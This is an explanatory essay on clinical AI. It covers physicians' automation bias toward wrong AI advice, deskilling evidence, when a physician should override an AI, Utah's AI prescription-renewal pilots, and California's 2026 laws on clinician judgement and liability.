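The harm was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which compared participants' answers before and after they saw the AI's feedback on X-rays. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. Committing to an answer first may have protected participants, but the images and readers also differed from those in the other studies.

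Average accuracy hides large differences between physicians. In *Do as AI say* (2021), incorrect advice about chest X-rays lowered physicians' accuracy overall, and a substantial minority, including some radiologists, followed it repeatedly. The experiment was online and had only eight cases, so it is better evidence that such physicians exist than of how common they are.

### Wrong advice from language models

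A language model can present a wrong diagnosis in fluent, plausible medical prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of how such errors affect physicians, run in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

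Physicians who received the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). Because three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups, the difference on the three altered cases was probably about twice as large.

Using ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it. A tool that displayed its answer automatically might have done more harm. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the physicians who received the errors did worse than they would have without it.

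Most randomised studies of diagnostic help from language models use written cases or structured tasks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information in a simulated consultation, and reports a sign of over-reliance.

A study of rare blood diseases comes closest to real edge cases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital five cases each, with admission notes from real patients. The physicians made a diagnosis, answered again after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and answered a third time after seeing the model's reasoning.

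The suggestions raised the less experienced physicians' scores to a level that no longer differed significantly from the specialists'. The specialists didn't improve significantly. The odds that a physician failed to improve were about 46 times as high when the right disease was missing from the ten suggestions as when it was included, with a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868.

Yu and colleagues conclude that wrong output often misleads physicians, but this odds ratio is poor evidence for that because it groups answers that stayed the same with answers that got worse. A list that omits the right disease is unlikely to improve a diagnosis, so most of the effect could come from physicians getting no help rather than being misled. Physicians also rated the wrong lists as less useful, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they had noticed the error.

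### Explanations

The trials offer little evidence that explanations help physicians notice when a system is wrong, although in principle a physician who sees the system's reasons should be able to tell when they are bad. The second mammography experiment tested explanations, including heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI. Radiologists often looked at the heatmaps, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. The same project also tried to influence radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand, which made no significant difference either.

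In the study of blood diseases, when the model's list left out the right disease, its reasoning did not make up for the omission. This result tests the explanation more fairly than it tests the list, since sound reasoning might have prompted a physician to think of the missing disease.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* is more positive, but its participants apparently received only correct advice. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept an answer will look helpful in such a study, but it might do harm when the answer is wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research consistent with this concern. Physicians deferred particularly strongly to a language model when they saw its explanation before they had thought about the case.

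### Thinking first

The Columbia researchers conclude that people should form their own view before they see the AI's answer. Their result conflicts with the heart-sound experiment, in which judging first brought no overall gain. The tasks differed, and a listener's impression of a heart sound may be too weak to stick with when a system with a claimed accuracy of 96% disagrees. A physician who has worked through a written case has reasons for her answer and can compare them with the model's.

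Independent judgement also can't prevent an omission error if the physician never looks at the case. A hospital can require radiologists to read every scan before they see the AI's result, but it can't easily require doctors to estimate every patient's risk of sepsis each hour before they know whether the system has raised an alert.

### Training and warnings

In the Pakistani trial, planted errors still misled physicians after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points.

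*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning on 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians received six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The light reflected the average rating given by three language models from different families.

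Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result for any remedy, though it comes from a preprint and the true effect could be small. Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so either one could account for the gain.

The light may work less well for edge cases. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, so there was no particular reason to expect the three other models to make the same ones. With an unusual patient, the models may all make the same mistake, as ensembles trained on the same data can, and the light would then be green. A physician who had learned to trust the light might check that answer less carefully than she would have without it.

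### Planted errors and real patients

Researchers plant errors because they need to know which answers are wrong, and because waiting for a good system to fail would take too long. As a result, AI fails far more often in these experiments than a hospital would tolerate. Half the recommendations were wrong in both the heart-sound experiment and the altered group of the Pakistani trial. Frequent errors give physicians more chances to become suspicious. In a hospital, where a good system may be right for weeks before it fails on a patient, physicians could be less alert.

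The planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Researchers can plant an error in an ordinary case, where they are confident that a competent physician knows the right answer, but in an edge case the physician may not know it either. Yu and colleagues found that the language models tended to do worse on records that the admitting physicians had also found difficult, with a correlation of 0.57 to 0.65. If this holds more widely, physicians are least able to correct the system on the patients for whom it most often fails. But the correlation was far from perfect, and in some cases the physician was entirely right when the model's list didn't include the disease.

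*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions a similar pattern in pathology, where an AI assistant improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow incorrect suggestions on hard cases.

Few experiments use rare diseases. One that did, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, had 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnose the same 40 cases twice in one day, first alone and then with help from a language model. They couldn't consult textbooks or websites, though many doctors would do that first if they didn't recognise a disease. Any improvement could also come partly from seeing the cases a second time.

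In other respects, physicians in a hospital have advantages that the experiments remove. They can examine the patient, read the rest of the record, order another test and ask a colleague. A physician who accepts a wrong answer about a ten-second recording might well reject it when she can see her patient getting worse. The Bactrim patient's physicians, for example, could tell how ill she was without an alert.

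*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* studied 38 intensive-care physicians in a physical simulation, which is closer to practice than a questionnaire. But a simulation still lacks the competing demands of a busy shift, which Schlicker and colleagues expect would make errors harder to notice. Nobody knows whether the extra information or the extra pressure of real practice matters more, so the rates in these experiments shouldn't be read as the share of errors that physicians miss in practice. The evidence that wrong advice makes physicians more likely to answer wrongly is much stronger, because it comes from several kinds of task and from randomised trials.

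### Does reliance on AI erode skill?

A physician can only catch a system's mistakes if she can still do the task without it. A 2025 study of 19 endoscopists in Poland suggested that this ability might fade. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards.

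The study compared two periods and had no control group of endoscopists who never used AI. Patients, workload or other conditions in the clinics may have differed between the periods. With only 19 endoscopists, a few could also have strongly influenced the average. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a hypothesis for further research.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

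| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 endoscopists) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. When the results were adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced.

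The trial was large enough to make this fairly informative. The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73. The Norwegian intervals for the before-to-after change were 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced endoscopists and 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced ones, so the Polish figure falls just outside both. The comparison is approximate because the two studies counted different things.

The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The inexperienced group was also still learning throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. And each endoscopist did at most about 300 colonoscopies with AI, too few to show the effects of a decade of reliance or of training with AI from the start.

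Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making physicians judge a case before seeing the system's advice might help preserve their skills, even though it didn't help them catch errors. But it would take more of their time, and a hospital that bought the software to save time may be reluctant to require it.

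## Should the physician have the final say?

A physician who can override the system can correct its mistakes, but she can also reject a correct answer. Whether she should have the final say depends on how often she does each and how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

### When an override helps

Suppose the physician and the system disagree about a patient and one of them is right. On average, an override helps if:

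p × H_system > (1 − p) × H_physician

Here p is the probability that the physician is right, given the disagreement and everything she knows about the patient. H_system is the harm of following the system when it is wrong, and H_physician is the harm of following the physician when she is wrong. If the two errors are equally harmful, she should override only when p is above 50%.

Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 990 are ordinary and 10 are edge cases. The AI is right about 95% of the ordinary patients and 40% of the edge cases, while the physician is right about 88% and 70%. The expected numbers of correct decisions are:

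| Who decides | Ordinary (990) | Edge cases (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 940.5 | 4 | 944.5 |
| Physician decides everything | 871.2 | 7 | 878.2 |
| Physician decides only the edge cases | 940.5 | 7 | 947.5 |

Letting the physician decide only the edge cases gains three correct decisions, but she has to identify those cases herself. If she wrongly overturns 2% of the AI's correct answers about ordinary patients while looking for them, she loses about 19 correct decisions. Her overrides then do as much good as harm only if an error on an edge case is about six times as harmful as an error on an ordinary patient.

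This is a little unfair to her, because she would also correct some of the AI's 50 or so mistakes about ordinary patients. She would need to correct about 16 of them to make up the difference. But she may also overturn more than 2% of the AI's correct answers. In the heart-sound experiment, participants rejected at least 9% of the AI's correct answers while it was still working well. At that rate, she would overturn about 85 correct answers, more than she could make up for by correcting every mistake the AI made. Those participants were mostly students and residents, and an experienced specialist might do better.

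Disagreement alone is a poor reason to override. If every decision is a yes or a no and the physician and the AI err independently, they disagree on 156 of the ordinary patients, and she is right on 44 of those, or 28%. They disagree on five or six of the edge cases, and she is right in 78% of those. If she can't tell which kind of patient she is treating, her chance of being right when they disagree is about 30%. To justify an override, she needs a reason to think the patient is unusual or evidence that the AI didn't have.

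The threshold changes when one error is more harmful than the other. Suppose a missed case of sepsis is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary examination and blood test. Without an alert, the physician should act on her own suspicion whenever the probability of sepsis is above 1/11, or about 9%. With an alert, she should dismiss it only when she is more than 91% sure that it is false. The old Epic model's alerts at Michigan were false 88% of the time, so a physician who knew nothing else about the patient should have checked every one.

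*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes a ward at 2 a.m. where an algorithm has raised three sepsis alerts in one shift. The latest is for a patient who has no fever and looks well, and the clinician has seconds to decide.

### Physicians with AI, and AI alone

A physician and an AI do not always do better together than either would alone, even though each can correct the other. Abdelqader and colleagues summarise a randomised trial in which physicians with access to an LLM were no better at diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, and the LLM working alone outperformed both groups. The physicians who had the LLM evidently missed some correct answers that it could have given them, perhaps because they rejected those answers or never asked the right question.

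In a test of AMIE, a research system for medical conversations, clinicians who used it on difficult cases produced better lists of possible diagnoses than clinicians who worked unaided or with ordinary search tools. One likely reason is that a physician can add the AI's suggestion to the list without giving up her own.

When a task needs a single answer, pairing a physician with AI may add very little. In the chest X-ray study of learned deferral, radiologists with AI were barely more accurate than the AI alone. Letting software choose whether the radiologist or the AI read each X-ray helped far more, so the radiologists evidently couldn't take advantage of the AI's strengths just by looking at its answer.

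Giving physicians the final say is harder to justify in mammography, because AI is good at the task. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* cites commercial systems that detected breast cancer at least as well as radiologists. A radiologist who can overrule such a system improves on it only if she can tell its mistakes from its correct answers. Even very experienced radiologists often failed to do this when researchers deliberately gave them wrong AI ratings.

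None of these results separates edge cases from other cases. The closest evidence is the review by Chen, Li and Lin, in which AI was more accurate than clinicians in familiar places but not in unfamiliar ones. This resembles a milder version of the worked example, although an unfamiliar place is not the same as an unusual patient.

### Systems that act without a physician

*Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* argues that AI can approach a physician's performance only in narrow tasks with standardised inputs, large and representative training data, stable conditions and objectively measurable results. Software that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy without a clinician nearly fits this description because it looks for one disease in one kind of photograph.

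Restricting which patients such software evaluates can exclude many edge cases. Children are an obvious group to exclude, because public collections contain so few of their retinal photographs. But software built to detect only retinopathy will miss other diseases that an eye doctor might notice while looking for it.

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that lets an AI system from the telehealth company Doctronic renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, the system reviews the patient's prescription history and asks clinical questions, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a physician.

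The limits are fairly strict. The pilot covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but excludes injections, pain medication and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but prohibits it from starting a new drug, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled substances.

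Physicians review every renewal in the first phase, but accounts differ on when this stops. Medical Economics (2026) gives the threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drug, while Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first 250 patients. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would average little more than one per drug.

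In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew long-term medication for stable adults after software checks for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and risk of suicide. Expect Fitness will write exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's software goes further because it can issue a first prescription. It scores acne from photographs of the face and chooses a treatment.

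According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), physicians check Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and those for the next 400 patients within about a week afterwards. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that, to move to a new phase, the software must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a reason why a patient should not get the drug.

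A perfect record on hard stops is a good requirement, but it means little if few patients who need a hard stop apply. If one applicant in 200 has a reason that should stop the prescription, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 include none, so the software could pass without being tested on one. The chance that the first 500 include none is 8%. For a danger that affects one patient in 4,500, roughly the extra risk of respiratory failure with Bactrim, that chance is about 90%.

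Restricting the choice of drugs protects patients better here. The Bactrim patient was taking an antibiotic for acne, but Nolla's pilot covers only eight products applied to the skin, such as creams and gels, and no pills. The usual side effects of these products are redness, dryness and peeling. The restriction reduces the harm a mistake can do, even if the AI can't recognise an unusual patient.

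### Were the physicians' overrides right?

A hospital that counts overrides learns how often its physicians disagree with the software, but not who was right. To learn that, someone has to judge the same cases again or follow the patients. Doctronic's pilot offers a small audit that re-judges cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months.

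The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the first physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate for 97% of these recommendations, so of every nine that the first physician overrode, the second thought about six were appropriate.

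Two-thirds of the overrides delayed a prescription for no benefit if the second physician was right each time, but there is no particular reason to trust the second physician over the first. The State of Utah reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that many of these cases had no clear answer. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the published figures don't include patient outcomes. The three cases in 100 where both physicians wanted more information are the most likely to include real errors.

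The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of the cases it had escalated for clinical reasons. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. State officials described the caution as good, and for edge cases they have the better argument, because an escalation that looks unnecessary for most patients may be the one that sends an unusual patient to a doctor. Tuning the system to the average reviewer's opinion could remove that escalation.

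The state's other findings are reassuring but limited. By about the third month, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that tried to manipulate the system found weaknesses, but officials thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

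Doctronic's earlier evidence was weaker than it sounded. The company told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) adds that in the company's study the AI reached the same diagnosis as the clinician in about four cases out of five. Treatments can match when diagnoses don't, perhaps because many minor illnesses are treated similarly, but a rare illness may need a completely different treatment. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing a prescription for a chronic disease.

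### What the physician can add

The strongest reason to let a physician overrule a system is that she may have information the system lacks. In a letter about the Utah pilot, the American College of Physicians wrote that a prescription renewal can depend on many things, including new symptoms, side effects, laboratory results, whether patients take their pills, and changes in what they want from treatment. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that every refill requires a fresh assessment and asked the state to suspend the pilot.

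The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a licensed physician was approving every renewal. This answers the complaint that no physician was involved, but only partly answers the one about missing information, because Doctronic's physicians judged each renewal from what the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a symptom, the reviewer wouldn't know about it either. The argument that physicians have extra knowledge therefore supports a physician who has examined the patient or knows her history much more than one who has never met her and approves a summary.

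Ordinary renewals may not involve much assessment either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record, and compares the information used in the pilot with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. Usual practice is a fairer standard than an ideal visit. Utah has since tightened its requirements on health records and continuity of care.

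A physician can also examine the patient, order a test, or wait a few hours and look again before accepting or rejecting the AI's answer. In the worked example, she was right in only 28% of her disagreements with the AI about ordinary patients. If a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity then supported her judgment, p would rise to 78%. The Bactrim patient's physicians had this advantage, since they could watch her get worse and rule out other causes one at a time.

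Software can request some of those tests too, and a cautious system can wait or ask for help. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* gives more weight to what software can't do, such as a physical examination. That is a good reason to keep physicians in charge of patients who need examining, but a weaker reason to put them in charge of reading a photograph.

The argument from accountability doesn't depend on whether the physician or the system is more accurate. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician. If so, she must be able to change the decision, since it would be unfair to blame her for something she couldn't prevent. Abdelqader and colleagues similarly advise against tools that shift liability to clinicians without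 giving them meaningful control.

But this shows only that responsibility and control belong together. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a US think tank, would give both to a company. It would license the company as a new kind of healthcare provider and require it to carry malpractice insurance and appoint a physician to oversee safety. Regulators could revoke the licence. It is hard to say whether this would hold companies to account as effectively as existing rules hold doctors before anyone has tried it.

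An accurate recommendation can also be wrong for a particular patient. Some patients, for example, will accept a higher risk of death to avoid months in hospital. A physician can ask what the patient prefers and depart from the recommendation if necessary. Strictly, though, this is an argument for giving the patient the final say. The World Medical Association supports a patient's right to refuse AI and be assessed only by humans, where feasible. Under the Cicero Institute's bill, patients could ask for a human review of a supervised system's decision, possibly at extra cost. Patients of a fully autonomous system would have to look for a human clinician elsewhere.

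Patients may also prefer the AI. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the director of the state's AI office described Doctronic's service as a "direct-to-consumer offering", which patients could choose for themselves.

### The case for letting AI decide

The experiments with planted errors show that physicians often fail to notice when a system is wrong, so requiring a physician to approve everything can provide much less protection than it seems to. AMIA, which represents medical informatics specialists, accepts this criticism but does not conclude that AI should act alone. It argues that a clinician at the point of care has too little information to be the only safeguard, and wants institutions to monitor systems as well. It also wants the strictest regulation for systems that act on patient data without a clinician.

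The World Medical Association recommends regular refresher training and simulations to keep physicians in practice. This is sensible, but planted errors misled physicians in the Pakistani trial despite their training. A better reply is that the experiments mostly tested physicians who had no particular reason to suspect an error. Their results are much stronger evidence against relying on routine checks than against letting a physician act when she has found something specific, such as a new symptom or a test result that the AI never saw.

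The second argument for AI is its higher average accuracy. In the worked example, the AI is right for 94.5% of all patients and the physician for 87.8%, so a hospital that let her decide every case would harm more people than it protected. The Cicero Institute's bill draws on this reasoning. A company would start with a provisional licence, normally for two years, during which regulators could require physicians to review a set number of cases. It could then get a full licence if its system met or exceeded human benchmarks.

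The AMA is more sceptical. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that systems that practise medicine on their own should meet very high standards, as humans must, and that he doubts they can. *AMA says doctors should be at the forefront of AI* (Lagasse, 2025) reports that the association wants physicians to take an active part in reviewing and validating AI outputs.

Whyte's doubt is harder to defend for narrow tasks in which AI already matches specialists. But average performance on a benchmark wouldn't resolve it for edge cases. The AI in the example would beat the physician comfortably across all 1,000 patients even though it got six of the ten unusual ones wrong. A regulator would need a separate benchmark for unusual patients, and there may be too few of them to measure performance.

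The bill would also make it difficult for a regulator to act on a suspicion. A new rule that materially restricted what AI providers may do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board and substantial evidence of a risk to patients. Gathering that evidence might take only weeks for a common failure, but it could take years for one that affects one patient in several thousand, and the system would keep making the same mistake in the meantime.

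The third argument concerns people who can't see a physician. The Cicero Institute points to rural hospital closures, scarce specialists and long waits, and argues that delaying the introduction of AI prolongs harm that patients already suffer. Comparing the AI with a good physician is irrelevant for such a patient, whose alternative may be no treatment.

This is a serious argument against requiring a physician to approve everything, and there is no good answer to it, because such a rule limits the supply of care to the time physicians have. Abdelqader and colleagues would still avoid autonomous diagnosis and prescribing unless formal evidence and governance support them. That is reasonable where a physician is available, but it leaves patients without one waiting.

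The size of the benefit is uncertain. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription. Applied to the deaths, that share would be 37,500, but his obstacles include the price of drugs, which easier renewals don't change. About three months into the pilot, Utah's AI office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

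Lack of access also makes an edge case more dangerous. Utah's pilots send doubtful cases to a physician, and Doctronic offers a free video visit. But a patient with a worrying rash or failing lungs may need to be examined in person, and a video visit won't help her much if the nearest clinic has closed. A wrong answer can be worse than none if it persuades her to stay at home.

The Cicero Institute's bill would let people who live in areas with too few doctors, or who have severe, multiple or terminal illnesses, use an AI provider despite limits on its location or number of patients. These patients have the most to gain, but those with several serious illnesses are also more likely to be edge cases. They would need a referral or statement from a licensed physician, which would protect them somewhat, but people with the least access to doctors would find it hardest to get one.

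### Authority without a duty to review everything

People in this dispute often conflate a physician's authority to reject or change any output with a requirement that she review every output before it takes effect. The World Medical Association combines the two in its definition of "physician-in-the-loop", which requires a physician to review and keep final authority over all AI outputs before they shape care. Yet the association accepts in the preamble that AI may work independently in well-defined tasks if humans remain accountable. The definition conflicts with the preamble if it applies to every task, but a physician could keep final authority without reviewing every case.

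The worked example shows why this might be better. Suppose the physician reviews only 50 of the 1,000 patients, because a nurse, a pharmacist, the patient or the software has raised a concern, and those 50 include five of the ten edge cases. If she takes over those five, she gains 1.5 correct decisions on average. She may still wrongly overturn 2% of the AI's correct answers about the other 45, but that would lose less than one correct decision on average. The result is a small net gain, whereas reviewing all 1,000 patients led to a net loss of about 16 correct decisions.

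Whether physician review helps depends on who raises the concern. If the 50 patients were chosen at random, there would be only one edge case per 100 patients reviewed, and the review would do slightly more harm than good to the patients in it. It could still help measure the system's errors. Software is poor at recognising subtly unusual cases, so patients and staff need a simple way to reach a physician. Nolla's patients can message one in the app at any time, although a patient who doesn't know anything is wrong has no reason to.

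The physician must also be able to use this authority in time. A physician who reviews an acne prescription a week later can still stop the cream before it does much harm, but reviewing a missed brain bleed a week later would be useless. When a mistake could cause severe harm before anyone could reverse it, the case for reviewing each decision before it takes effect is much stronger, provided the reviewer has the time and information to judge it. AMIA's principle that oversight should increase with the risk of harm leads to the same arrangement.

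Which physician holds the authority also matters. At the Utah licensing board's meeting in March 2026, the director of the AI office said that individual physicians could not opt out of the Doctronic programme because the choice belonged to the patient. The physician who first prescribed the drug may know why a patient needs an examination before the next renewal. Under that rule, the physician could advise the patient not to use the service but could not exclude the patient from it.

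## What does the law say about overriding, and who is liable?

A physician may have the authority to override an AI system and still lose her job for doing so, or lose a lawsuit if her decision turns out badly. Laws on clinical AI can protect her judgement, the act of overriding, or her position afterwards. On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1979, which protects clinicians' judgement. The same day he vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected staff who override and limited one way of shifting blame onto staff who don't.

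### California protects the judgement

AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care.

This protects the ability to judge but does not require anyone to use it. Holland & Knight's law firm summary, *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), goes further than the text by describing a duty to ensure that clinicians exercise independent judgement. If a physician was free to refuse recommendations but accepted every one without thinking, she might breach other duties, but her hospital would not have breached this one.

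An earlier version required more. Farouk (2026), in *Vote NO on AB 1979*, objected on behalf of the state's hospitals that they would have to "ensure" both that clinicians exercised independent judgement and that no decision rested solely on AI. He argued that only the clinician can do that, so the hospital would be legally responsible for something outside its control. The experiments on automation bias support him, since physicians followed many wrong recommendations that they were free to reject. Lawmakers changed the wording, and the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) lists the association as neutral on the amended bill.

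The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes Mia Bonta, the assembly member who wrote the bill, acknowledging the same weakness. She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a systematically biased model assisted them, and said that having a human in the loop is not a panacea.

The law doesn't define "reasonable steps". A hospital that ordered its staff to accept every output would clearly violate the law. A hospital that allowed overrides but punished people for making them would probably violate it too, because a nurse who expects to lose her job has little real ability to use her own judgement. But AB 1979 gives her no way to complain about the punishment, so any protection from it is indirect.

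Enforcement is also limited. The state's medical boards handle violations by physicians, and a licensing board can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The new section sets no fine. It also provides no enforcer for cases where a hospital simply fails to take reasonable steps, although it preserves any remedies under other laws.

The duty applies when a system's output informs care, which leaves another gap for edge cases. A risk score shown on the screen is clearly an output, even when the score is low. It is less clear whether the absence of an alert, as in the Bactrim patient's case, counts as one.

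### A ban on acting alone

AB 1979 also prohibits these institutions from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Reminders and other messages that require no professional judgement are exempt.

Much of this repeats existing law. According to the Medical Board of California, only a licensed human may practise medicine in the state, and AI may not diagnose or treat a patient. A physician can use AI as a tool and doesn't always have to see the patient in person, if that meets the standard of care.

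The ban makes prescription pilots like Utah's unlikely in California clinics. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, which draws on reporting by the Mercury News, lists prescribing and ordering tests among the tasks AI may not do alone. It adds that nobody seems sure whether the law stops anything hospitals do now. Spokespeople for Bonta and for the California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill, offered no examples of current practices it would stop.

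AB 1979 is harder to apply to software that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy without a clinician. It has no exception for FDA-authorised products, so the software's legality could depend on whether reading a retinal photograph counts as a function reserved for licensed people. If it does, a physician may have to confirm each result, which would remove much of the benefit for clinics without an eye specialist.

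Newsom also vetoed SB 903, which would have required licensed professionals to approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and triage decisions in psychotherapy. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, reports that he objected to how broad the restrictions were, including the requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening results. Some states are stricter than California and others more permissive. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) notes that Nevada bans AI mental health chatbots, while Utah expressly permits them if they disclose that they are AI.

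### The bill that would have protected the person

The fear that employers would pressure staff to defer to AI led to AB 2575. Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, argued that workers also risk professional and legal blame when they follow an AI recommendation that fails (statement quoted in Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026).

The bill's final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have prohibited an employer from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" her decision to override an AI output or to rely on one. Covering both decisions was sensible, because protecting only overrides would have given a nurse worried about retaliation a reason to reject advice she thought was right.

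The word "solely" makes the protection much narrower. If a hospital fires a nurse partly for overriding a sepsis alert and partly for being late twice that month, the override is not the sole reason, so she is not protected. Holland & Knight reports that Newsom considered the "solely" standard impractical.

He also objected that the state's Labor Commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacks the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. But the bill would not have required the commissioner to decide whether the worker had met the standard of care, and the commissioner's findings would not have settled a malpractice case.

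But the objection has some force, because if a hospital says it fired a nurse for bad care, the commissioner has to decide whether that was the real reason, which is difficult without some idea of whether the care was bad. Other evidence can help, such as how the hospital treated colleagues who made similar mistakes without overriding software. A specialist panel could also have advised the commissioner, so the difficulty looks more like a reason to change the procedure than to drop the protection.

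A coalition that included hospitals and physicians had opposed the bill more fundamentally. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter dated 18 August, argues that the bill would let staff override AI without review or supervision, and would expose a hospital to liability if it responded to a clinician's mistake with peer review or discipline.

Lawmakers amended the bill three more times after that letter. The version they passed still required staff to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures, so a hospital could have disciplined someone for a dangerous override. But the hospital could not have relied on a policy that required staff to accept the AI's output. The coalition also complained about paperwork, and the final text contained no disclosure requirements.

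Many hospitals might want a rule that staff must take a blood test within an hour of a sepsis alert. A hospital could call this an ordinary written procedure, while a nurse who had examined the patient and thought the test pointless could call it a requirement to defer to the software. The bill had no criteria for telling the two apart. The rule may be good for the average patient if most alerts are false but a missed case is very dangerous.

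Dropping the disclosure requirements was a loss for unusual patients. The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have let clinicians request a summary of a system's intended patients, its known limitations and the data behind it. A physician who knew that a product's training data included no children would have had good reason to distrust its advice about a child.

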